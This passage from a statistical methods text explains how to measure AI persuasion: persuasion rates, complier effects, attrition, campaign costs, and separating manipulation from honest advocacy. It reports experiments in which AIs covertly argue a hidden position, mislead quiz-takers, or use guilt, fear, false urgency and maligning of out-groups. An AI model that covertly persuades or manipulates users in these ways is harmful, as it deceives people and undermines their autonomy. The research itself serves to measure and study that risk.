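The formula gives 21% for all three populations. The third is far-fetched, because the AI would have to dissuade everyone who was going to buy, but it is consistent with the data.

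When the uplift is positive, the formula therefore gives the lowest persuasion rate that fits the data. Jun and Lee show that the two rates alone cannot support a higher minimum. The shortfall is easy to calculate for any assumed amount of backlash:

true persuasion rate = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) + A ÷ (1 − p₀)

In the second population, A is 5 people in 100, so the shortfall is 5 ÷ 70, or 7 percentage points. A researcher who doubts monotonicity can report the persuasion rate for several plausible values of A.

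Without assuming monotonicity, the quiz results fit any persuasion rate from 22% to 64% for deception and from 41% to 100% for honesty. Those ranges overlap, so the finding that honest persuasion succeeded more often depends on backlash having been small.

In the quiz, Liu and colleagues looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and who had presumably noticed that it was misleading them. They chose the answer Claude argued for 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Someone who ignored Claude would choose that answer about half the time, because which of the two answers Claude argued for was random. These people therefore seem to have discounted Claude's advice without, on average, doing the opposite, though some individuals may have done so.

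In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals might have caused a backlash, but the model may also have used them when people were already resisting.

The formula fails outright on the health result that counted against monotonicity earlier. Of 546 people who read cards praising a supplement they already leaned towards or were neutral about, 315 (57.7%) strengthened their preference. Of 600 people who talked to the model with a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, only 300 (50%) did. The formula gives

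(50.0 − 57.7) ÷ (100 − 57.7) = −18%

A share of people can't be negative, but the 95% interval runs from −34% to −4%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, although this was one of many comparisons. If the result is taken at face value, at least 8 people in 100 would have strengthened their preference after reading the cards but not after talking to the model.

The two rates in this case are compatible with a true persuasion rate anywhere from zero to 100%. The model may have strengthened the preferences of none of the 42 people in 100 whose preferences the cards would not have strengthened. Or it may have strengthened the preferences of all 42, while failing to do so for 50 of the 58 people whose preferences the cards would have strengthened.

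For a negative effect, Sheps divides by the share of people who would otherwise have made the target choice. That gives 7.7 ÷ 57.7 = 13%, so the model turned at least 13% of would-be strengtheners away from that choice. Huitfeldt describes the switch relative risk, whose denominator depends on the direction of the effect, so an analyst doesn't have to guess in advance whether the AI will help or hinder the target choice.

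If choices are partly random and the AI raises everyone's chance of buying from 30% to 45%, the formula still gives 21%. The figure then means that the AI cut each person's chance of not buying by 21%, from 70% to 55%, and it is no longer a share of people.

### Baselines close to 100%

The formula divides by 1 − p₀, so when almost everyone makes the target choice anyway, a small error in p₀ changes the persuasion rate a lot. Suppose 95% of people get a trick question wrong on their own and 97% get it wrong after talking to an AI. The persuasion rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. If the true baseline error were 94%, the rate would be 50%, and if it were 96%, the rate would be 25%.

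A baseline of 30% and a rate of 58% with the AI also give a persuasion rate of 40%. In this case, a one-point error in the baseline changes the result only to 39% or 41%.

Estimating the persuasion rate precisely takes many participants. Even with 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the trick question's persuasion rate runs from −12% to 68%, while the interval for the uplift runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. The experiment would show quite precisely that the AI changed few answers, but it would provide almost no information about how persuasive the AI was to the few people it could have misled.

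Averaging persuasion rates across questions can give too much weight to a question with few people left to persuade. Suppose the AI raises wrong answers from 95% to 97% on one question and from 50% to 60% on another, and the same number of people answer each. The persuasion rates are 40% and 20%, and their simple average is 30%. That average counts both questions equally, although the first had only 5 people in 100 left to mislead and the second had 50. Adding up the people before dividing corrects for this and gives (2 + 10) ÷ (5 + 50) = 22%. Jun and Lee combine groups of students in this way.

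The attributable share is unstable when the target choice is rare. If 5 out of 500 people fall for a scam in the comparison group and 10 out of 500 do after talking to an AI, the attributable share is 50%. Two more victims in the comparison group would cut it to 30%.

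## Adjusting for people who never receive the persuasion

An AI can't change the choice of someone who never hears from it. In most of the experiments described so far, nearly everyone assigned to the AI talked to it, because the conversation was part of a survey they were paid to finish. Outside a survey, many people ignore a chatbot, close it after one message or never bring up the subject it was instructed to promote.

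Statisticians call receiving the assigned treatment "compliance". Liu and colleagues used the same word in their quiz experiment for choosing the answer that a persuader argued for. Someone who talks to an AI as assigned and then rejects its advice has complied in the statistical sense but not in theirs. "Take-up" is a less confusing name for receiving the persuasion.

### From being assigned to being persuaded

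Suppose researchers randomly give 100 people an app whose assistant recommends the bad investment, and give another 100 the same app without the assistant. In the group with the assistant, 40 people open the chat, and 36 of the 100 buy the investment. In the other group, 30 buy it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned:

intention-to-treat effect = 36% − 30% = 6 percentage points

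This is the uplift from being given the assistant, averaged over everyone given it, including the 60 people who never opened the chat. To work out the effect of talking to the assistant, we need a second set of types, which group people by whether they receive the persuasion rather than by what they choose.

| Take-up type | Receives it if assigned | Receives it if not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No |
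| Always-taker | Yes | Yes |
| Never-taker | No | No |
| Defier | No | Yes |

If there are no defiers, the people who receive the persuasion are compliers and always-takers in the assigned group, and only always-takers in the comparison group. The difference in take-up is therefore the share of compliers. Assignment doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers receive, so if it influences choices only through receipt, the whole intention-to-treat effect comes from compliers:

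intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × average effect on compliers

Dividing both sides by the share of compliers gives

complier average causal effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in take-up

In the example, this is 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 percentage points, because the 6 extra buyers must all have come from the 40 people who opened the chat.

The division multiplies the estimate and its confidence interval by the same factor, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 19 points for the intention-to-treat effect and from about −18 to 48 points for the complier effect.

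### How a chatbot study can break the assumptions

The formula is valid only if assignment is random, assignment affects choices only through receipt of the persuasion, and take-up is monotonic, meaning there are no defiers (people who would receive the persuasion only if assigned not to). Researchers control assignment, so the first assumption usually holds at the start of a study, but it can fail later if they analyse only some of the people they assigned.

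Assignment can influence people's choices even if they never have a conversation. For example, an invitation to "ask our assistant why this fund is beating the market" advertises the fund and may persuade people who never open the chat to buy it. The formula would count their purchases as effects of the conversations and overstate the complier effect.

Defiers are probably rare, but a participant might refuse to use an assistant that researchers recommend and look for one out of curiosity when nobody mentions it. More commonly, people in the comparison group use a similar chatbot of their own. That doesn't bias the formula if researchers measure it, but ignoring it makes the difference in take-up look too large and the complier effect too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tracking actual use with logs or screen recordings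 for this reason. It also recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check.

Adjustment is also harder when "receipt" means having a particular kind of conversation, because participants influence how the conversation goes. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine researchers assigning a rude chatbot to a therapist and an internet troll. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll trades insults. Only the troll has a rude conversation, so any complier effect of rudeness describes people like the troll.

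The same problem arises when researchers want to measure the effect of guilt-tripping itself, rather than the effect of a chatbot instructed to guilt-trip. The user's replies affect how much guilt-tripping occurs. The instructions probably also change the length of the messages and the number of facts in them, so assignment to the chatbot could affect the outcome in ways other than through guilt-tripping. The estimated effect of assignment remains valid, but Fresh and Shin point out that it may not closely match what the researchers set out to measure.

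### People who quit or barely chat

Dropping everyone who didn't have a proper conversation, instead of using the formula, brings back the self-selection that random assignment removed. Suppose the assistant has no effect, but 18 of the 40 people who open the chat were going to buy the investment anyway. Comparing those 40 with the whole comparison group gives 45% against 30%, an apparent uplift of 15 points.

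Filtering can also make an effect look too small. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, reports both filtered estimates and complier effects, which use every transcript. The filter kept 91% of baseline transcripts, 58% of those in which an agent was instructed to deceive, and 20% of those in which an agent was instructed to coerce. For deception, the filtered estimate was 0.343 and the complier effect was 0.417, so filtering understated the effect by about a sixth. For coercion, the figures were 0.131 and 0.095, so filtering overstated the effect by more than a third. The choice of method hardly mattered for persuasion, because agents instructed to persuade almost always tried to. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.190 and the difference in take-up was 0.931, which gives a complier effect of 0.204.

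People who leave a study before answering the final questions cause a similar bias, and researchers can't simply add them back to the analysis because their final answers are missing. Chatting takes more effort than reading or watching, so more people often drop out. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the conversations meant to debunk a theory, 3 dropped out of irrelevant conversations and nobody dropped out of a group that read a list of facts. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts* (2026), also on conspiracy beliefs, 5.1% of people assigned to a full AI conversation left without giving a final rating. Excluding those who left because the connection to the AI failed, the figure was 3.7%, compared with about 1% in the other two groups.

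Equal dropout rates are reassuring, but the remaining groups may still differ, because an AI might drive away sceptics while a dull control task drives away impatient people. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, lost 29% of its 870 participants, including 14 from whom the agent received no reply. It reports no evidence that dropout differed between conditions, citing a p-value of 0.064. This is weak reassurance, because chance alone would produce differences at least that large only about one time in 16. Many of those who left never reached the conversation, which fits the study's explanation that most losses were technical.

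Researchers can calculate how much attrition could have biased the estimated uplift. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to each group, 950 remain in the AI group and 990 in the comparison group, and 45% and 30% of those who remain choose the target. The observed uplift is 15 points. If every missing person in the AI group would have refused the target and every missing person in the comparison group would have chosen it, the uplift would be about 12 points, and in the opposite case it would be about 18. Attrition at these rates couldn't account for all of a 15-point effect, but it could account for all of a 2-point effect.

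Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give a range for the effect on people who would stay in the study whichever group they were assigned to. They assume that assignment affects dropout in only one direction. The researcher removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share, once by removing those with the highest outcomes and once by removing those with the lowest. The two resulting estimates are the ends of the range. In the example, removing 40 people from the comparison group gives a range of about 14 to 18 points.

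Hackenburg and colleagues found that attrition differed between groups in two of their four experiments with expert persuaders, with more people leaving conversations with humans. The AI's lead over the humans stayed above zero across the full range of the Lee bounds. The conspiracy study with 32 dropouts also used these bounds, but its main analysis kept the dropouts and assumed that their beliefs hadn't changed. That assumption is sensible for someone who left after one message but riskier for someone who left in anger after ten.

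Preventing attrition is better than correcting for it. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) suggests starting with a phase that is identical for everyone, so that people who are likely to leave do so before they learn their assignment. It also recommends telling participants roughly what they will do, how long it will take and the minimum they will earn. In chatbot studies, researchers can also send anyone who abandons the conversation on to the final questions.

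### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the largest test so far of take-up in AI persuasion, a field experiment. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file uploads and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Most conversations ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, but participants could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

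In the covert group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The instructions allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without those instructions. The survey at the end of the eight weeks included another chatbot conversation. The researchers assigned 632 of these people to an openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and everyone else to a conversation about autumn.

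Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. They paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject. After five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added the same economics story and suggested conversation topics to the app for all three groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end. This kept the comparison between groups valid, but more people encountered the subject than would have if they had simply used the app.

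Opinion in the covert group moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with everyone who used the unmodified chatbot (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069). Attrition is unlikely to have distorted this result, since about 81% of each group answered the final survey and respondents had similar characteristics in all three groups. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41).

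The obvious explanation for this tenfold gap is that many people never received the covert persuasion. To test it, Velez and colleagues counted someone as having received it if the chatbot argued the assigned side in at least one conversation. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised that share by 51 percentage points. The complier effect is therefore

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

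The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. If everyone had received the covert persuasion and reacted as the compliers did, the effect would have doubled from 0.034 to 0.068. That would have closed only about a tenth of the gap with the open conversation. Even among people who received it, the covert persuasion was about a fifth as strong as the open conversation.

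The last comparison is imperfect because the complier effect applies to people whose everyday conversations gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them, while the 0.36 is an average over everyone assigned to the open conversation. Compliers might be harder to persuade, for instance because they had already thought about economic policy.

The open conversation also came minutes before the final questions, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks earlier. The complier effect was 0.14 among people who had a conversation suitable for raising basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.087 among those who had one within seven days. These groups depend on what people did after assignment, and Velez and colleagues warn against reading the results as causal. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the effect fading over time explains some of the gap, but even the 24-hour figure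 is only about two fifths of 0.36.

### Whether a passing mention counts

The simplest explanation for the weak effect is that people received so little persuasion. When the chatbot brought up basic income covertly, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard the assigned argument at all heard it in fewer than three conversations on average.

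An earlier trial on the same platform supports this explanation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. This hidden but on-topic persuasion was about half as effective as the open conversation about basic income, although the topics and comparison conditions differed.

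The complier effect depends on the choice to count one remark as receipt. Suppose receipt required three conversations instead of one, and assignment raised the share of people who reached that threshold by only 15 points. The same data would give 0.034 ÷ 0.15 = 0.23, more than three times the published complier effect. But people who heard the argument once or twice would then count as untreated, and the formula would attribute any effect of assignment on their opinions to the smaller group who reached three conversations because of assignment.

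The same objection applies, more mildly, to the published definition. The chatbot mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group but argued the assigned side to only about 44% of them. Some people therefore heard a neutral or hedged remark and were counted as not having received the persuasion. If those remarks moved them in the intended direction, the estimate of 0.068 is too high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a much stricter threshold, use of the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. That might suit a productivity study, but in a persuasion study it would count someone who discussed half of their decisions with the AI as unexposed. A low threshold is safer, provided researchers also report how much persuasion people above it received.

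Velez and colleagues also tested whether people with more exposure were persuaded more. They replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded than that group.

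This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment can't distinguish between no benefit from extra exposure and a fully proportional one. If each conversation had an equal effect, the whole-group result of 0.034 would imply a difference of only about 0.03 between those two thirds, or a slope of roughly 0.014 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The measured slope was −0.003, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038, which includes both 0 and 0.014.

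### A persuasion rate of 120%

The persuasion rate has its own take-up adjustment, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in their study of Fox News. It divides the complier effect by the share of people who would not otherwise have made the target choice, and researchers usually take that share from the comparison group:

usual adjusted rate = (intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in take-up) ÷ (1 − comparison rate)

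Suppose 50% of the comparison group and 62% of the assigned group choose the target. In the assigned group, 20% talk to the AI, and nobody in the comparison group can. The complier effect is 12 ÷ 0.20 = 60 percentage points. Dividing that by the 50% who would not otherwise have chosen the target gives a persuasion rate of 120%.

Jun and Lee explain that the 60 points describe compliers but the 50% describes everyone, so the ratio is generally not the persuasion rate of any group. It is correct only if compliers are as likely as everyone else to choose the target without the AI. That can't be true here, because if half of the compliers would have chosen the target anyway, the AI could have raised that share by at most 50 points, not 60.

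Suppose instead that 20% of compliers would choose the target untreated. The table shows what happens among 100 people.

| | Compliers | Never-takers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Choose the target if not assigned | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Choose the target if assigned | 16 | 46 | 62 |
| Would not choose it without the AI | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Moved by the AI | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The AI persuaded 12 of the 16 compliers who would not otherwise have chosen the target, so the true persuasion rate among compliers is 75%. Jun and Lee call this the local persuasion rate.

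Researchers can calculate it if they know both the choice and the take-up of each person. In the assigned group, 34 people neither talk to the AI nor choose the target, and they must be never-takers. In the comparison group, 50 people do neither, and these include compliers as well. Subtracting one from the other leaves the 16 compliers who would not choose the target unaided:

local persuasion rate = (62 − 50) ÷ (50 − 34) = 12 ÷ 16 = 75%

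Researchers sometimes know the overall take-up rate but not which individuals received the persuasion, as when one survey measures viewing and another measures votes. The example would then show only that the local rate is at least 60%, because the AI moved 12 of the 20 compliers.

With no take-up data at all, they can still divide the intention-to-treat effect by the share who would not otherwise choose the target:

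lower bound = (62 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 24%

This is a minimum for the persuasion rate in the whole population, because it is calculated as if the AI could persuade none of the 34 never-takers who would not choose the target. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had talked to it, and if all 34 had, the rate would be 46 ÷ 50 = 92%. Take-up data can therefore lower the maximum from 100% to 92%, but Jun and Lee prove that they can't raise the minimum.

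These calculations also assume monotonicity of choices, meaning that persuasion never turns anyone away from the choice it promotes. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that without this assumption the complier calculation still gives a minimum for the persuasion rate, as the basic formula does.

Real data can also produce impossible results. In the experiment with free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, 34.6% of people offered a subscription said they had voted for the Democratic candidate, compared with 29.6% of the others. The offer raised regular newspaper reading by only 6.4 points, from 49.9% to 56.3%, because many people already read a paper. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 110%. Jun and Lee's local rate is 81%, but dividing by such a small difference in take-up makes it very imprecise, and even its 80% confidence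 interval runs from 12% to 100%.

When the usual formula gives a believable number, readers have no sign that the data may not establish it. In one of the American voter-turnout experiments that Jun and Lee re-examined, turnout was 47.2% in the assigned group and 44.8% in the comparison group, and take-up differed by 27.9 percentage points. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Without individual take-up data, the results establish only that the rate was at least 8.6% among compliers and at least 4.3% in the whole population.

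### Reach and the cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign or regulator usually wants to know how many choices an AI will change in total. There are two correct ways to calculate this:

extra target choices = people assigned × intention-to-treat effect

extra target choices = extra people reached × effect on those people

If a company gives 100,000 people the app from the first example, the first calculation gives 100,000 × 6% = 6,000 extra buyers, and the second gives the same total, 40,000 × 15% = 6,000. Multiplying 100,000 by the complier effect would give 15,000, which is too high because 60,000 of those people never open the chat. The intention-to-treat effect already accounts for them, so multiplying it by 40,000 adjusts for them twice and gives only 2,400.

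When a survey experiment requires everyone to talk to the AI, adjusting for take-up changes little, because the unadjusted effect is already close to the effect on people who receive the persuasion. But the experiment doesn't measure how many people the persuasion would reach outside the study. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for reach by treating persuasion as two steps. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it, and a campaign has to pay for both steps.

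Two survey experiments with over 10,000 people tested the accepting step, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, some of which were real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, support for the promoted immigration policies was still about 5 percentage points higher five weeks later, among the two thirds of participants who answered again.

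To estimate the cost of getting people to receive the persuasion, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about immigration. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation adds 0.05 supporters on average, a persuaded voter costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting them through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48.

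The comparison figure for video adverts was $100 per person persuaded. Campaign professionals put the price at about $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advert in the real world has only 1% of the 5-percentage-point effect it has in a survey, where people have to pay attention. Each showing then has an effect of 0.05 percentage points, so the cost per person persuaded is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

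They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and the ranking depends almost entirely on that choice. The table uses the same prices under different assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that remains in the real world | Cost per voter with adverts | Cost per voter with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

The published comparison uses the lowest figure for adverts and the highest figure for chatbots. Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose lowest answer was the 1% used for adverts and whose median answer was 14%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But at the median, adverts cost $7 per voter, which is cheaper than chatbots even if chatbots lose none of their effect.

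A chatbot should keep more of its survey effect than an advert does, since someone who types replies is paying attention. But to be cheaper than the advert, it would have to keep at least 48 times as large a share. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that it would lose some of its effect. When they paid people to chat, users wrote nothing in 59% of conversations, and many of the rest were brief. The cost is $53 if everyone who wrote at least one message counts as fully persuadable, but the typical survey participant wrote four messages. If only people who wrote at least twice count, the cost rises to about $73. Chen and colleagues also compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific engaged more than people recruited through Meta.

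Reach also limits how far a campaign can expand. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Multiplying that share by the 5-point effect gives an average effect of 0.044 points per person who saw the invitation, about the same as the 0.05 points assumed for a video advert. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters. Prolific is cheaper per person, but its 110,000 active American users would yield only 5,500 supporters.

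The dollar figures are from early 2025 and apply to models that have long since been surpassed. They also apply only to a persuader who has to buy people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, and for that case the experiment by Velez and colleagues measured receiving and accepting the argument together. Its estimate for a yes-or-no version of the question was about 1 percentage point, which includes people who never heard the argument and so needs no further adjustment for take-up. That is about 10,000 more people on the company's side per million users, with a 95% interval from 16,000 fewer to 37,000 more. These figures assume that users would talk to the chatbot as often as people who were paid to.

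## Separating manipulation from ordinary persuasion

An AI can talk people into a bad investment with lies and guilt, or by describing the fund's real advantages. Uplift over unaided choice includes the effects of both. Isolating the effect of manipulation takes a comparison with an AI that argues for the same target honestly:

manipulation effect = rate with the manipulative AI − rate with an honest advocate

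Suppose 30 out of 100 people buy the investment unaided, 41 buy it after talking to an honest advocate, and 45 buy it after talking to a manipulative AI. The manipulative AI's uplift is 15 percentage points, but honest arguments could have produced 11 of those, so the manipulation effect is the remaining 4 points.

The honest advocate should have the same target as the manipulative AI and, as in any comparison between AIs, the same model, information and length limits. A neutral assistant recommends whatever suits the user, so comparing it with a manipulative AI changes the AI's goal as well as its methods.

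Researchers comparing a manipulative AI with an ordinarily persuasive one should match what the two are given, but not everything they write. An AI that can invent evidence has more evidence to offer, which is part of how manipulation works. Trimming the conversations to the same number of claims would therefore remove some of the effect.

An advocate limited to true statements would have almost nothing to say for some targets, such as the wrong answer to the quiz question about the invented "Shiamesh" civilisation. Nearly all of a deceptive AI's uplift on such a question comes from deception, so a group that answers alone is a good enough comparison. An honest advocate is a more useful comparison when people could reasonably argue for the target, as with a public policy or a choice between two sound funds.

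### Two versions of the AI with the same goal

The Google DeepMind experiments come close to this design, because Akbulut and colleagues gave both versions of their AI the same covert goal but told only one to manipulate. The last column of the table below gives the difference between the two versions in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate | Difference between the AIs |
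|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | Finance | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 (−3 to 9) |
| | Public policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | 49.1% | 3.4 (−3 to 9) |
| | Health | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% | 14.4 (8 to 21) |
| Strengthened belief | Finance | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 7.4 (2 to 13) |
| | Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% | 1.1 (−4 to 6) |
| | Health | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 8.7 (3 to 14) |

In finance, the manipulative AI flipped the beliefs of 30 more people in 100 than the cards did, but the AI that wasn't told to manipulate flipped 27 more than the cards. In health, the manipulative AI flipped only 9 more people in 100 than the cards did, but 14 more than the other AI, which did worse than the cards. The AI therefore looks most effective in finance when compared with the cards, while the instruction to manipulate made the most difference in health.

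Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two AIs on most outcomes, and concluded that using more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily make an AI more successful. But the groups were too small to rule out modest effects. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,000 people per group, and each group had about 500 to 700.

All six differences in the table favour the manipulative AI. Their precision-weighted average is about 6 points (interval 4 to 8), or about 4 points (interval 1 to 7) without the health results. The instruction to manipulate therefore probably changed some additional beliefs. It had less effect on actions such as signing a petition or staking a bonus, where every difference between the two AIs was below 2.5 points and none was statistically significant.

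The large effect in health may not be due to manipulation. Participants rated the manipulative health AI 3.2 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.3 for knowledge, and the one told not to deceive 2.7 and 2.8. In public policy, the two AIs' ratings were almost identical. The instruction to manipulate may have made an otherwise stilted health adviser more engaging. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated the AI higher because it had persuaded them.

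### The effect of hiding the goal

The AI told not to deceive also had a covert goal, so it wasn't a fully honest advocate. Participants in the finance and health experiments believed they were testing an AI platform, and didn't know it had instructions to favour one option. Akbulut and colleagues count undermining transparency as part of manipulation. Both AIs hid their goal, so any effect of hiding it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. If people would have been more wary of an AI that disclosed its goal, the table understates the full effect of manipulation.

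*Just the Facts* gives a rough estimate of how much disclosing an AI's persuasive intent changes its effect. In the first experiment, an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure, and by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. After adjustment for initial belief, disclosure reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase.

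Disclosure may therefore make a persuader only slightly less effective, although the data don't rule out that it halves the effect. The AI in that experiment was also arguing against beliefs that were mostly poorly supported. People might react more strongly to learning that a financial adviser has instructions to push a particular fund.

An experiment with four groups of AI users could separate the effect of hiding the AI's goal from the effect of manipulative tactics. Two groups would use an AI that discloses its goal, and two would use an AI that hides it. Within each pair, one group's AI would have permission to use manipulative tactics and the other's would not.

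### How often the AI manipulated people

To check what the two AIs did, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model as a judge. It searched every AI response in the public-policy experiments for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", or blaming and disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
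- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the AI told not to deceive. Each conversation contained at least five exchanges. If every response had the same independent chance of containing a cue, 84% of five-response conversations with the first AI would contain at least one, compared with 37% for the second. The true figures are probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations. Still, many people whose AI was told not to deceive may have encountered manipulation, so the experiment compared a higher rate of manipulation with a lower one.

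In conversations where a language model played the participant, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of responses from the AI told to manipulate, 22.3% from the AI told not to deceive, and 1.9% from an AI told to help the user decide. A persuasive goal seems to lead to some manipulative behaviour even without an instruction to manipulate, at least with simulated users.

These rates depend on the judge's accuracy. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time. Errors in the human labels may explain some of this disagreement. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than chance would predict, and with ordinary people slightly less.

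The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since it is large and the same judge assessed both AIs. The exact rates are much less certain, because they depend on how one distinguishes, for example, mentioning a real danger from appealing to fear.

### Why cue correlations can mislead

In the policy experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the AI favored, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the user's environment were associated with more. This doesn't show that guilt backfires or that maligning works, because the AI chose the cues while reading the person's replies rather than at random.

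Suppose 100 participants are receptive and 100 are resistant. Guilt has no effect on anyone, and 60% of receptive people and 20% of resistant people change their minds whether or not the AI uses it. The AI tries guilt on 20 of the receptive people and, because they keep disagreeing, on 80 of the resistant ones.

| | Receptive people who changed | Resistant people who changed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
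| AI used guilt | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28% |
| AI did not use guilt | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52% |

The rate of changing minds is 28% with guilt and 52% without it, so guilt seems to reduce persuasion by 24 points, although it had no effect. Even if guilt had raised everyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 points, the rate with guilt would be 38%, well below the 52% without it.

Positive correlations can mislead in the same way. Someone who already distrusts the police might lead the AI to criticise them and might also be easy to turn against police use of facial recognition, one of the policies in the experiments.

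Randomly assigning the AI's persuasion strategy solves this problem. When *Just the Facts* instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies for persuading people on political issues. Telling it to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Moral reframing moved opinion less than the basic instruction did. Researchers could test guilt the same way, by randomly assigning people to an AI told to use it or one told not to.

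### Adding tactics to a hidden goal

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, an agent with a hidden harmful goal did not cause more harmful choices when it was also given a list of psychological tactics. The rates of harmful choices with and without the list differed by at most 2 points for both financial and emotional decisions.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. The financial result was 68 harmful moves in 114 decisions with the list of tactics and 70 in 114 without it. Even if each decision were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −15 to +11 percentage points, so the tactics may still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

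The list might have added little for at least three reasons. The agent without it could already use any tactic it knew, and had instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities. The agent with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics, such as making the user feel good, and used guilt in only 2.4% of its financial messages and 5.1% of its emotional ones. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the other agent.

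The trial therefore tested whether a list of tactics makes a manipulative agent more effective. Neither agent argued honestly for the harmful option, so the trial did not test whether manipulation works better than honest persuasion.

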